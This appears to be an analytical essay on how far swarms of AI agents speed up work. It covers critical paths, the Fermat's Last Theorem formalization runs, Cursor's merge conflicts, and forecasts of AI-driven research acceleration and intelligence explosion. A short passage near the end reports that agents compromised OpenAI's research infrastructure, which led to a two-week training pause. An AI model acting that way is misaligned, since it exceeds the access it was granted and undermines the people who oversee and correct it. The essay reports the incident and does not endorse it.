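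Halfway down, a random variation improves on its parent by 0.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of four variations gains about 1.3 points, and the best of 16 about 2.0, so the first three extra agents add more than the next twelve. A team that wants the best score should put a moderate number of agents on the most promising branch and follow it deep. A team that wants coverage should spread its agents across whatever steps are ready. In Chai's standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step whenever an existing agent runs out of ready steps. This suits coverage because it keeps agents busy, but a busy agent may be working on a branch that will never contain the best recipe.

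Separate searches can also raise the best score, because the simulation makes some starting directions better than others. A typical graph's best recipe scores 0.83 on Chai's scale, and about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores 0.95 or more. If six independent searches each explored a graph completely, there would be a 67% chance that at least one found such a recipe, but they would not finish any one graph sooner.

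These conclusions depend most on how soon variations stop helping. In the simulation, the average variation helps until two thirds of the way down the graph. If it stopped helping after one third, the best recipes would tend to lie in shallower layers, and a wide team would do better on both scores. Chai's settings reproduce the position of the best recipe fairly well, at 94% of the depth for the language-model search and 88% for the image search, where the real figure was 92%. But these are only two searches, and each real graph depends on which variations the agents chose to try. A different team might have produced a graph with another shape.

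Tests on real tasks also suggest that no single combination of parallel agents and successive rounds is best. *SwarmResearch* (2026) compared different combinations under a fixed budget. The best one varied by task and had more agents than rounds on four of the five tasks. An orchestrator that adjusted the number of agents during the search beat the best fixed combination on four of the five tasks.

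*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), which used agents to search for solutions to two problems in theoretical physics, found that agents that shared results beat isolated ones with the same instructions and tools. On one problem, 18 agents scored 10.56 in 2 hours, while 5 agents scored 7.06 in 8.4 hours, a similar number of agent-hours. A swarm of 48 scored 10.76 in one hour. On the other problem, all three swarm sizes scored about 16. These are single runs, but they suggest that adding agents beyond 18 mainly made the search faster.

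### Choosing the size of a team

Ord has proposed a simple estimate of how many extra tokens agents need to finish faster by searching together. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent for the same performance, so it could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, a swarm with ten times as many agents achieves only as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens.

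This can be written as a speedup of n^λ for n agents, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If an agent-hour costs c and finishing an hour sooner is worth v, the total cost of the agents and the delay is lowest when

n = λv / ((1 − λ)c).

If agents cost $20 an hour and each hour saved is worth $100, the best number of agents is 5 when λ is 0.5 and about 12 when λ is 0.7. The formula assumes the speedup continues at the same rate, so it overestimates the best number once the span limits the search.

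Another possible guide is the number of tokens each agent uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents on application-building tasks. But tokens per agent can fall simply because more agents share the work, and total tokens kept rising as agents were added. A team of eight may therefore use the fewest tokens per agent and still cost more than the time it saves is worth.

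When agents divide a task with a known graph, the calculation is more direct. The parallelism, rounded up, is a good size to start from. It then pays to add an agent if

v × (hours saved) > c × (extra agent-hours).

The web application has a parallelism of 1.71, which suggests starting with two agents. Suppose again that each added agent needs an extra hour of reading, and that every agent costs $20 an hour from start to finish, even when idle. The last two columns show the cost of the agents plus the cost of waiting.

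| Agents | Hours | Agent-hours | Cost of agents | Total if an hour is worth $50 | Total if an hour is worth $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | $480 | $1,680 | $4,080 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | $640 | $1,440 | $3,040 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 | $840 | $1,540 | $2,940 |
| 4 | 14 | 56 | $1,120 | $1,820 | $3,220 |

The second agent saves 8 hours for $160, so it is worth adding if saving an hour is worth more than $20. The third saves 2 hours for $200, so it is worth adding only if saving an hour is worth more than $100. The fourth saves no time. If agents cost money only while they work, the third adds only $20, for its hour of reading, so the threshold falls to $10 an hour.

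## What do the largest agent runs show?

The largest published runs of 2026 used from a few dozen to 30,000 agents. Two of them proved the same theorem three months apart with very different teams. Reports of such runs usually give the number of agents and the wall-clock time, which put upper limits on the work and the span but don't measure either.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that human readers would skip. A project at Imperial College London began formalizing a proof of the theorem in 2024 and has funding until 2029.

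In August 2026, a team of dozens of Claude agents finished a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reported that the agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many lines as Mathlib, the community library it builds on. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to find the overall route themselves. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, occasionally told them which parts to do first.

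In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from a Columbia University lab, adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, so the 11 days don't cover quite all the effort. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group at Columbia had built for formalizing mathematics.

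### Using a theorem before anyone has proved it

Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe how agents use this to split up a proof:

1. An agent that wants to prove a theorem works out which smaller theorems, or lemmas, would be enough, and posts their statements.
2. It writes a proof of the theorem that relies on those lemmas, even if nobody has proved them yet. The platform accepts this proof if it has no other gaps.
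3. Other agents prove the lemmas or split them further.
4. Once every lemma under a theorem has a proof, the platform automatically marks the theorem as proved.

Chen and colleagues use the example of the Sensitivity Conjecture, which concerns cubes in many dimensions and was proved in 2019. The main proof relies on three lemmas about matrices and a smaller fourth lemma. An agent can prove any of the four without downloading the main theorem.

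Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, because a change could break every proof that relies on it. If a statement turns out to be false, an agent can post a disproof. During work on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent disproved a lemma that another had proposed. The first agent then posted a new version with the missing condition, and it completed that branch of the proof.

Stating all the theorems before proving any of them can greatly shorten the span. Suppose a proof has 20 levels of theorems, each relying on the level below, and each theorem takes two hours to prove from the ones under it. If agents start at the bottom and finish each level before starting the next, the proof takes 40 hours. If all the statements exist from the start, enough agents can prove every level at once and finish in two hours.

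The Fermat agents were in between, because they had to work out most of the statements as they went. The shared graph lets agents work without waiting for each other's proofs, but they can't start proving a lemma until it has been stated. If it takes half an hour to see which lemmas a theorem needs, work on the bottom level can begin after 9.5 hours, and the whole proof takes 11.5 hours.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows agents working on proofs well before the lemmas they relied on had been proved. By the ninth day, they had finished all sixteen steps of one part, although these still relied on an unproved result. At 10:00 pm on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem.

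Agents could also see from the graph which statements still needed proofs, so an agent that finished one could immediately find another. This is close to the greedy rule that no worker stays idle while a step is ready. The agents proved about 2,100 theorems in the first two days and more than 3,000 a day after the sixth day. That suggests they seldom ran out of statements to prove, although the number of agents may have changed during the run.

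### What the separate files cost and saved

Keeping proofs separate added to the total work. In its own assessment, which Anthropic quotes, Claude estimates that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma, which a single author would have proved once and reused, appears in more than 300 files.

One risk of relying on unproved statements is that they may be false, so agents usually checked each one before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at 10:10 am and had finished a corrected version of the whole branch by 12:54 pm. On the last day, a false lemma passed one agent's review, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

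Another risk is a circular argument, in which two theorems each rely on the other. Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements directly below it, so the team also had to check the tree as a whole. The morning after the 11 days ended, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems, and a day later it built them as a single project.

In return, the agents avoided a merge queue. In an ordinary Lean project, changing a file means recompiling everything that depends on it, so contributors have to merge changes into the main version one at a time. Chen and colleagues report that this queue had been the bottleneck in earlier large swarms. If the Fermat agents had merged their theorems one at a time, at a minute each, merging alone would have taken 20.5 days. To fit into 11 days, each merge could have taken no more than 32 seconds.

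An earlier swarm of this kind formalized a combinatorics textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines of Lean with 30,000 agent runs and about $100,000 of computing. On Prove2Me, six agents later wrote 151,000 lines for a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days. The books differ and the later agents used newer models, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the platform alone. But the number of agents is a poor predictor of how much a project will produce.

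### Estimates that were badly wrong

On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan listed an estimate of "1–3 weeks" for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main parts of the proof. At about 3:30 pm, the estimate dropped to between a few days and a week. An agent proved the last piece at about 9:40 pm.

On the tenth day, an agent took over a step that the plan estimated would take "weeks" and finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes. Two weeks would have been about 150 times as long. The step went quickly mainly because the agent had already written a proof that contained the hard part in another form. An estimate based only on the step's statement could not have accounted for that.

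Some estimates were too low. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project rated at "months". That rating was too high, because a week later the agents had finished the case of Ribet's theorem that they needed. These examples come from a selection of notable moments, so they don't show how large the typical error was.

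Errors like these can lead a team to treat the wrong branch as the critical path. Suppose two branches run in parallel, and the plan estimates 14 days for the first and 3 for the second. The second appears to have 11 days of slack, so most agents join the first. If the first actually takes one day and the second takes five, the second was the critical one. A team can limit the damage by recalculating the critical path whenever a step finishes and moving agents as soon as an estimate proves wrong.

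### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

That autumn, Anthropic repeated the proof with a much larger team. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that 1,000 agents finished it in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher suggesting priorities.

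One lead agent was instructed to split the problem and assign the parts to the 999 helpers. If the lead had spent a minute on each helper, handing out the first round of tasks would have taken almost 17 hours. The agents also had a shared database for claiming tasks, exchanging notes and recording finished work. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and submitted proofs to a shared main version, where a program checked them.

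When 100 agents shared one machine, it often ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

The rerun was about nine times as fast as the first run, but the two runs differed in more than team size. The rerun's agents used an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. They also received 47 proved lemmas from the first run, a one-sentence sketch of the argument, and a list of 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones). A single lemma can rest on a large branch of the proof, so the 47 lemmas may represent more of the work than their number suggests when compared with the 29,511 theorems.

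The milestones and the definitions they use probably also saved the second team time. That team could start in 60 places at once, while the first had to work out how to divide much of the argument.

Judging by the token counts, the second team's ninefold speedup came about equally from needing less work and from working faster. The team needed only a third as many tokens as the first and wrote them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. At the second team's rate, writing the original 6 billion tokens would have taken about 86 hours, a little under a third of the first run's time.

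A team at least ten times as large therefore wrote only about three times as fast. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, about 190 agents writing continuously would match the second team's output. Many of the 1,000 agents were probably waiting at any given moment, either for Lean to check a proof or for useful work. To measure the effect of team size itself, Anthropic would have to give teams of several sizes the same model and lemmas.

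### Merge conflicts in Cursor's swarms

Merging can delay ordinary programming even more than mathematics, because agents often need to change the same files. The coding-tool company Cursor has a swarm in which planner agents split up a goal and worker agents carry out the pieces. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an old and a new version of the swarm on the same task, rebuilding the database program SQLite in Rust.

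The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored their programs on a test suite the agents didn't know about, which contains millions of database queries with known answers. The table shows the runs in which Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in about two hours | 68,000 | about 970 |
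| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Most conflicts in one file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Cursor paused the old run before the two-hour mark because conflicts were accelerating. Conflicts fell under the new design mostly because it made far fewer changes. The old run had about one conflict per change, while the new run had at most about one for every two changes, assuming it kept up its early pace for four hours.

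The file with the most conflicts in the old run shows how conflicts can lengthen the critical path. Changes to the same file have to go in one after another, because each has to fit with the result of the last. If each of the file's 7,771 conflicts had taken ten seconds to resolve, resolving them all would have taken 21.6 hours. This chain formed because 1,173 agents worked on the file, which no planner had intended.

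The old run also produced three separate SQL packages because planners had solved the same problem without knowing about each other. In the new design, planners make the design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. They must not leave the same question to two branches. When two agents' changes conflict, a third agent merges them. When a file grows too large, the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it.

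After four hours, the four new runs had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, and the Grok 4.5 run had passed 80%. The old runs had passed 11% to 77%. All four new runs eventually passed every test. Both versions used the same models and time limits, but Cursor changed many other things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most.

The cost depended heavily on which model did the routine work. The most expensive new run used GPT-5.5 throughout and cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went to the workers. The cheapest used Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's smaller Composer 2.5 for the workers, and it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers.

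A better planner does not always make the whole run cheaper. With the same worker model, planning with Claude Fable 5 cost slightly less than planning with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the total cost was substantially higher.

### Two large runs at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Its agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run used 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, the run totaled 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent.

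The 88 hours may not include all of the thinking behind the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Much of the agents' effort may also have gone into approaches that failed, so a team that already knew the right approach might need far fewer agent-hours, and possibly less time.

The other run needed much less exchange between agents. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. The data showed how mouse brain cells respond when researchers disrupt particular genes, and covered 1,947 disruptions in more than 7.7 million cells. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents analyzed the data in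 32 minutes.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes agents that examined the cells' responses and searched the scientific literature separately before the system combined their findings. An agent studying one gene seldom has to wait for the result on another, so most of the analyses can run at once. The total work was at most about 1,040 agent-hours, which would take one agent about 43 days.

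This doesn't mean the team was nearly 2,000 times as fast as one agent doing the same job. The single agent that the researchers ran for comparison did less thorough work. In the largest workload, it cited 11 sources, while the team cited more than 700. In 60 blind comparisons, experts preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties. Only laboratory tests, not expert preferences, can show whether the proposed explanations are right.

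The researchers also estimated that a person would need several months to a year. They based this on assumed reading times and did not time anyone.

### What finishing times reveal about span

A run takes at least as long as the span of the method it used, so its wall-clock time is an upper limit on that span. Its agent-hours are similarly an upper limit on the work. Both limits cover only what the agents did during the run, given what they started with.

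| Run | Agents | Hours, the most the span can be | Agent-hours at most | What the agents finished | Known sources of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | Dozens | about 264 | about 26,000, for up to 99 agents | Formal proof by a known route | False statements, duplicated lemmas |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 | 28,700 | Formal proof, given milestones and 47 lemmas | Shared machines in smaller trials |
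| SQLite, new design with Grok 4.5 | Not reported | 4 | Unknown | Program passing 80% of tests | Fewer than 1,000 merge conflicts |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 | 880,000 | Proof of infinite speeds | Not reported |
| Brain-cell data | 1,946 | 0.53 | about 1,040 | Reports with leads for experiments | Not reported |

Some of these limits are probably far above the true span. The August run shows that the agents' method for proving Fermat's Last Theorem had a span of no more than 11 days, but a larger team using the same method might have finished much sooner. The old SQLite run with Grok 4.5 puts no limit on the span at all, because Cursor stopped it before it had finished. (Carlini's C compiler run gives a limit of two weeks for a compiler with some parts still missing.)

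The figures also can't be used to calculate parallelism, because dividing 880,000 agent-hours by 88 hours only gives the number of agents, 10,000. If all of them had been doing necessary work the whole time, the parallelism would have been at least 10,000, since the span can't exceed 88 hours. But an agent can be busy repeating another's work or following an approach that fails, and such activity isn't evidence of how far the necessary work could be divided.

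Unusually, the full dependency graph of the Fermat proof is public. The timeline gives the number of theorems but not the length of the longest chain of dependent theorems. Anyone with the files could find that length by going through the graph once, as in the forward pass of the critical path method, and counting each theorem as one step.

According to Claude's assessment, a complete build, which checks the proof, takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores. The longest chain of checks therefore takes no longer than that, and all the checks together take at most about 563 core-hours. Writing the proof took far longer, so neither figure is a very useful limit on the span of the agents' work.

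The length of the longest chain would help show how much time the agents saved by relying on unproved theorems. The August team's 99 agents spent at most about 53 minutes of agent time per theorem on average. At that pace, proving a chain of 300 theorems one after another would take about 265 hours, slightly longer than the whole 11-day run. A much longer chain would suggest that the agents could not have finished in that time by starting at the bottom and waiting for each proof.

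## How far can many copies speed up research?

A research program links many long tasks together, and agents can't do all of its steps. Testing a new training method, for example, means waiting for free computers, then for the training run, and then for someone to decide whether the results justify a larger run. Running thousands of copies of a model gives a company much more labor, but it doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

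### Waiting for experiments

Suppose one round of research takes 14 days. The researchers spend 2 days designing an experiment, 3 days writing the code and 2 days analyzing the results. They also wait 1 day for computers to become available, 5 days for the experiment to run and 1 day for a manager to decide what to try next. Labor and waiting each take 7 days. If agents did all the labor instantly, a round would still take 7 days, so the research would go only twice as fast.

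Amdahl's formula gives the general case, with waiting in place of the serial share.

| Share of time spent waiting | Labor 3 times as fast | Labor 10 times as fast | Instant labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.00 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

These limits hold only while the experiments stay the same. If agents find a way to learn as much from a smaller model in 2 days instead of 5, a round with instant labor takes 4 days instead of the original 14, and the research goes 3.5 times as fast. The queue and the manager's decision would still take 2 days, but that would be half of the round instead of a seventh. With enough computers, the agents could also test several ideas at once and need fewer rounds.

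Eth and Davidson (2025) rely on this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs would slow this down, but they reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the waits could keep getting shorter.

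### The parallelization penalty

Even without any waiting, ten times as many researchers may not produce ten times the progress. The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of growth in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the rate at which they add new ideas. The constant δ sets the scale, and φ describes how much existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's discoveries. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and writers on AI often call it the parallelization penalty.

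If λ is 0.5, ten times as many copies of a model raise the pace of research by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and a hundred times as many raise it by a factor of 10. The same number of copies thinking ten times as fast can raise it by up to a factor of 10, but reach that limit only if nothing else holds them up. They do a year's work, including reading one another's results, in about five weeks, so they don't duplicate any more work than before. In the 14-day round, though, thinking and coding ten times as fast would raise the pace by a factor of only 1.82.

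Faster copies can therefore be worth paying for even when the budget covers fewer of them. Suppose a budget covers 100 copies at normal speed, and a fast mode generates 2.5 times as many tokens per hour at twice the price per token. A fast copy costs five times as much per hour, so the budget covers only 20. With λ at 0.5, the pace is proportional to √100 = 10 for the normal copies and 2.5 × √20 = 11.2 for the fast ones. If the fast mode costs six times the normal price per token, the budget covers fewer than seven fast copies and the pace falls to about 6.5.

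The formula puts no limit on the speedup because it has no term for the longest chain of dependent steps. With λ at 0.5, it gives a thousandfold speedup for a million copies, even if each discovery depends on a six-month experiment. It can still describe the effect of duplicated work over some range of team sizes.

### Estimates of λ

Historical data on research make λ surprisingly hard to measure. If the number of researchers and the stock of ideas both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that

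growth rate of ideas ÷ growth rate of researchers = λ/(1 − φ).

The data therefore determine the ratio on the right, which Forethought calls r, but not λ. For example, r is 1.25 if λ is 0.5 and 1 − φ is 0.4, and also if λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 0.8. The two cases look identical during steady growth, but a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would raise the pace of research by a factor of 3.2 in the first and 10 in the second. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem in its main measure by dividing growth by the effective number of researchers, which amounts to setting λ to 1.

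Forethought's forecasts depend heavily on r, which Davidson describes as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative thinking put into research doubles. If AI does the research and better software supplies more AI labor, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. λ determines the size of the first jump when a company suddenly gains millions of copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Eth and Davidson's report both draw heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied how research effort turns into software progress.

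Ord's estimate for AI swarms, about 0.5 to 0.7, is more direct because it compares swarms with single agents. The larger of the two Fermat teams had at least ten times as many agents as the smaller and wrote about three times as fast. That fits the lower end of Ord's range, though the larger team also used a newer model.

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. According to Clark, Ord had hoped the value of λ for AI agents would be lower, which would have made an explosion less likely. But Ord estimated λ from swarms working on separate tasks. A research program lasting months may have more duplication, and it has waits that those tasks didn't.

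### Replacing computing power with labor

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of computing power as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. If progress requires large experiments, extra labor may eventually stop helping. How soon that happens depends on how well labor can replace computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or finding bugs before a run starts.

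Economists often describe this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Let K be computing power and L be labor, both equal to 1 today, and let a be the weight on computing power. The pace of research is

(a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, unlimited labor can raise the pace only to a^(1/ρ). The table shows the effect of adding labor while computing power stays fixed, with a = 0.5. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.5 L^0.5, which has no upper limit.

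| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No limit |

The first row repeats the 14-day round. When half the time is spent waiting and nothing can shorten the wait, the CES function reduces to Amdahl's formula. Tenfold labor has a fairly similar effect in all four rows, so data from a period of modest growth can't easily show which row is right. The rows differ greatly only with far more labor than any company has had.

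The ceiling also depends on a, which reflects how scarce computing power is to begin with. A reply in the online discussion of Forethought's note describes a hypothetical company with today's computers and only one researcher, who thinks ten times as slowly as a typical employee. If a were 0.5 for that company, the first row would imply that a billion brilliant colleagues could at most double its pace, which is absurd. The company is so short of labor that a would have to be close to zero. Real companies are not that short of labor, but their computing power has grown much faster than their staff. If a were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the ceiling in the first row would rise from 2 to 5.

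Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing power were good substitutes in one version of their model, but labor could hardly replace computing power in another version, which accounted for the ever larger models that experiments near the frontier need. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

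### What agents do at OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting 8 hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* confirms the rapid growth, measuring use by what it would cost at list prices.

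Agents have also become more successful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help. The estimates come from OpenAI's second report, from November.

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate depended strongly on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needs both, faster monitoring may save little time if a person still has to write the serving code.

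People stay on the critical path even in many tasks that agents complete. According to the September report, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Suppose an agent works for an hour, then waits three hours for a researcher to spend five minutes answering a question. The task takes four hours instead of one, even though the researcher did very little work.

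OpenAI also sorted agents' output tokens by type of research activity. The count rose for every type between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. People still set research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development in November.

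Agents seem to have shortened some waits for help. Several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

### Where the waiting has moved

Experiments have increased far less than the use of agents. Naam (2026) points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that token use per researcher at OpenAI had grown 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured labor and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1, well below Ord's estimates.

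Neither token use nor the number of experiments is a very good measure of research progress. Researchers may spend many tokens on code they never use, and they may learn more from an experiment that agents helped design than from an older one. The increase in experiments also can't all be credited to agents, since OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period.

Later data suggest the same. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, charts in OpenAI's November report show that agent use had risen about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. We would expect this if the critical path had moved from writing code to getting computing time or deciding what to test. But these figures don't show how many days a project spends in each stage, so they can't distinguish between those two explanations.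 OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, and expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

A human decision can also lengthen the critical path. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Extra research agents could not have ended the pause without OpenAI's approval.

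On August 7, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction delayed work on Astra, but other projects that had been waiting for computing power could go ahead.

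### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a large acceleration is possible despite these waits. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks and concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

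Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling in pace that AI could plausibly explain. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects to this extrapolation. A team with faster labor can write code and fix failures in hours instead of days, but it still needs computing time, power and clean data to test its ideas. O'Shei also mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. These reports are weak evidence, but if they are accurate, much depends on why labor rose twelvefold while the pace of research only doubled.

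One explanation is a parallelization penalty with an exponent of about 0.28, since 12^0.28 is about 2. Another is that about 45% of the time was originally spent on waits that extra labor doesn't shorten. Both match today's figures but lead to different forecasts. If researchers became 120 times as productive, the pace would be about 3.8 times the original under the first explanation and only about 2.2 times under the second.

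*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That favors the first explanation, or at least suggests that the waits can get shorter. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

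Grendel1209 considers OpenAI's data a reason to doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, one would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too. However, the number of experiments is a poor test of this, because researchers can also make faster progress by choosing better experiments.

### Forethought and Naam

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect much larger gains once AI can do all of the research. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates compare software improvements alone with recent progress from software and computing power combined.

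Naam agrees that parallel agents can solve many problems faster but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. Beyond the first few agents, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Full automation would not remove these diminishing returns, and Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

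Running many copies can sometimes add ability as well as speed. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, teams that shared discoveries often solved a game that no single agent solved within the same limits, though this was only one of the 25 games.

Forethought's argument also doesn't require a swarm of today's models to solve the hardest problems, because faster progress on ordinary problems could produce a better model, which could then attempt harder ones. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, similarly wonders how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving. Naam answers that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the outcome depends on whether better models make up for the added difficulty. In Jones's equation, this is a disagreement about r, which λ alone can't settle.

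λ would matter more if the search for better models has a long critical path. In Chai's graphs of recipe searches, the best recipe usually lies at the end of a long chain that extra agents can't shorten.

### Amodei and Soares on serial time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science greatly, but only up to a limit. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. But cells and animals would grow no faster, and scientists often need to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. A cure for a disease may therefore have a minimum development time that more intelligence can't reduce.

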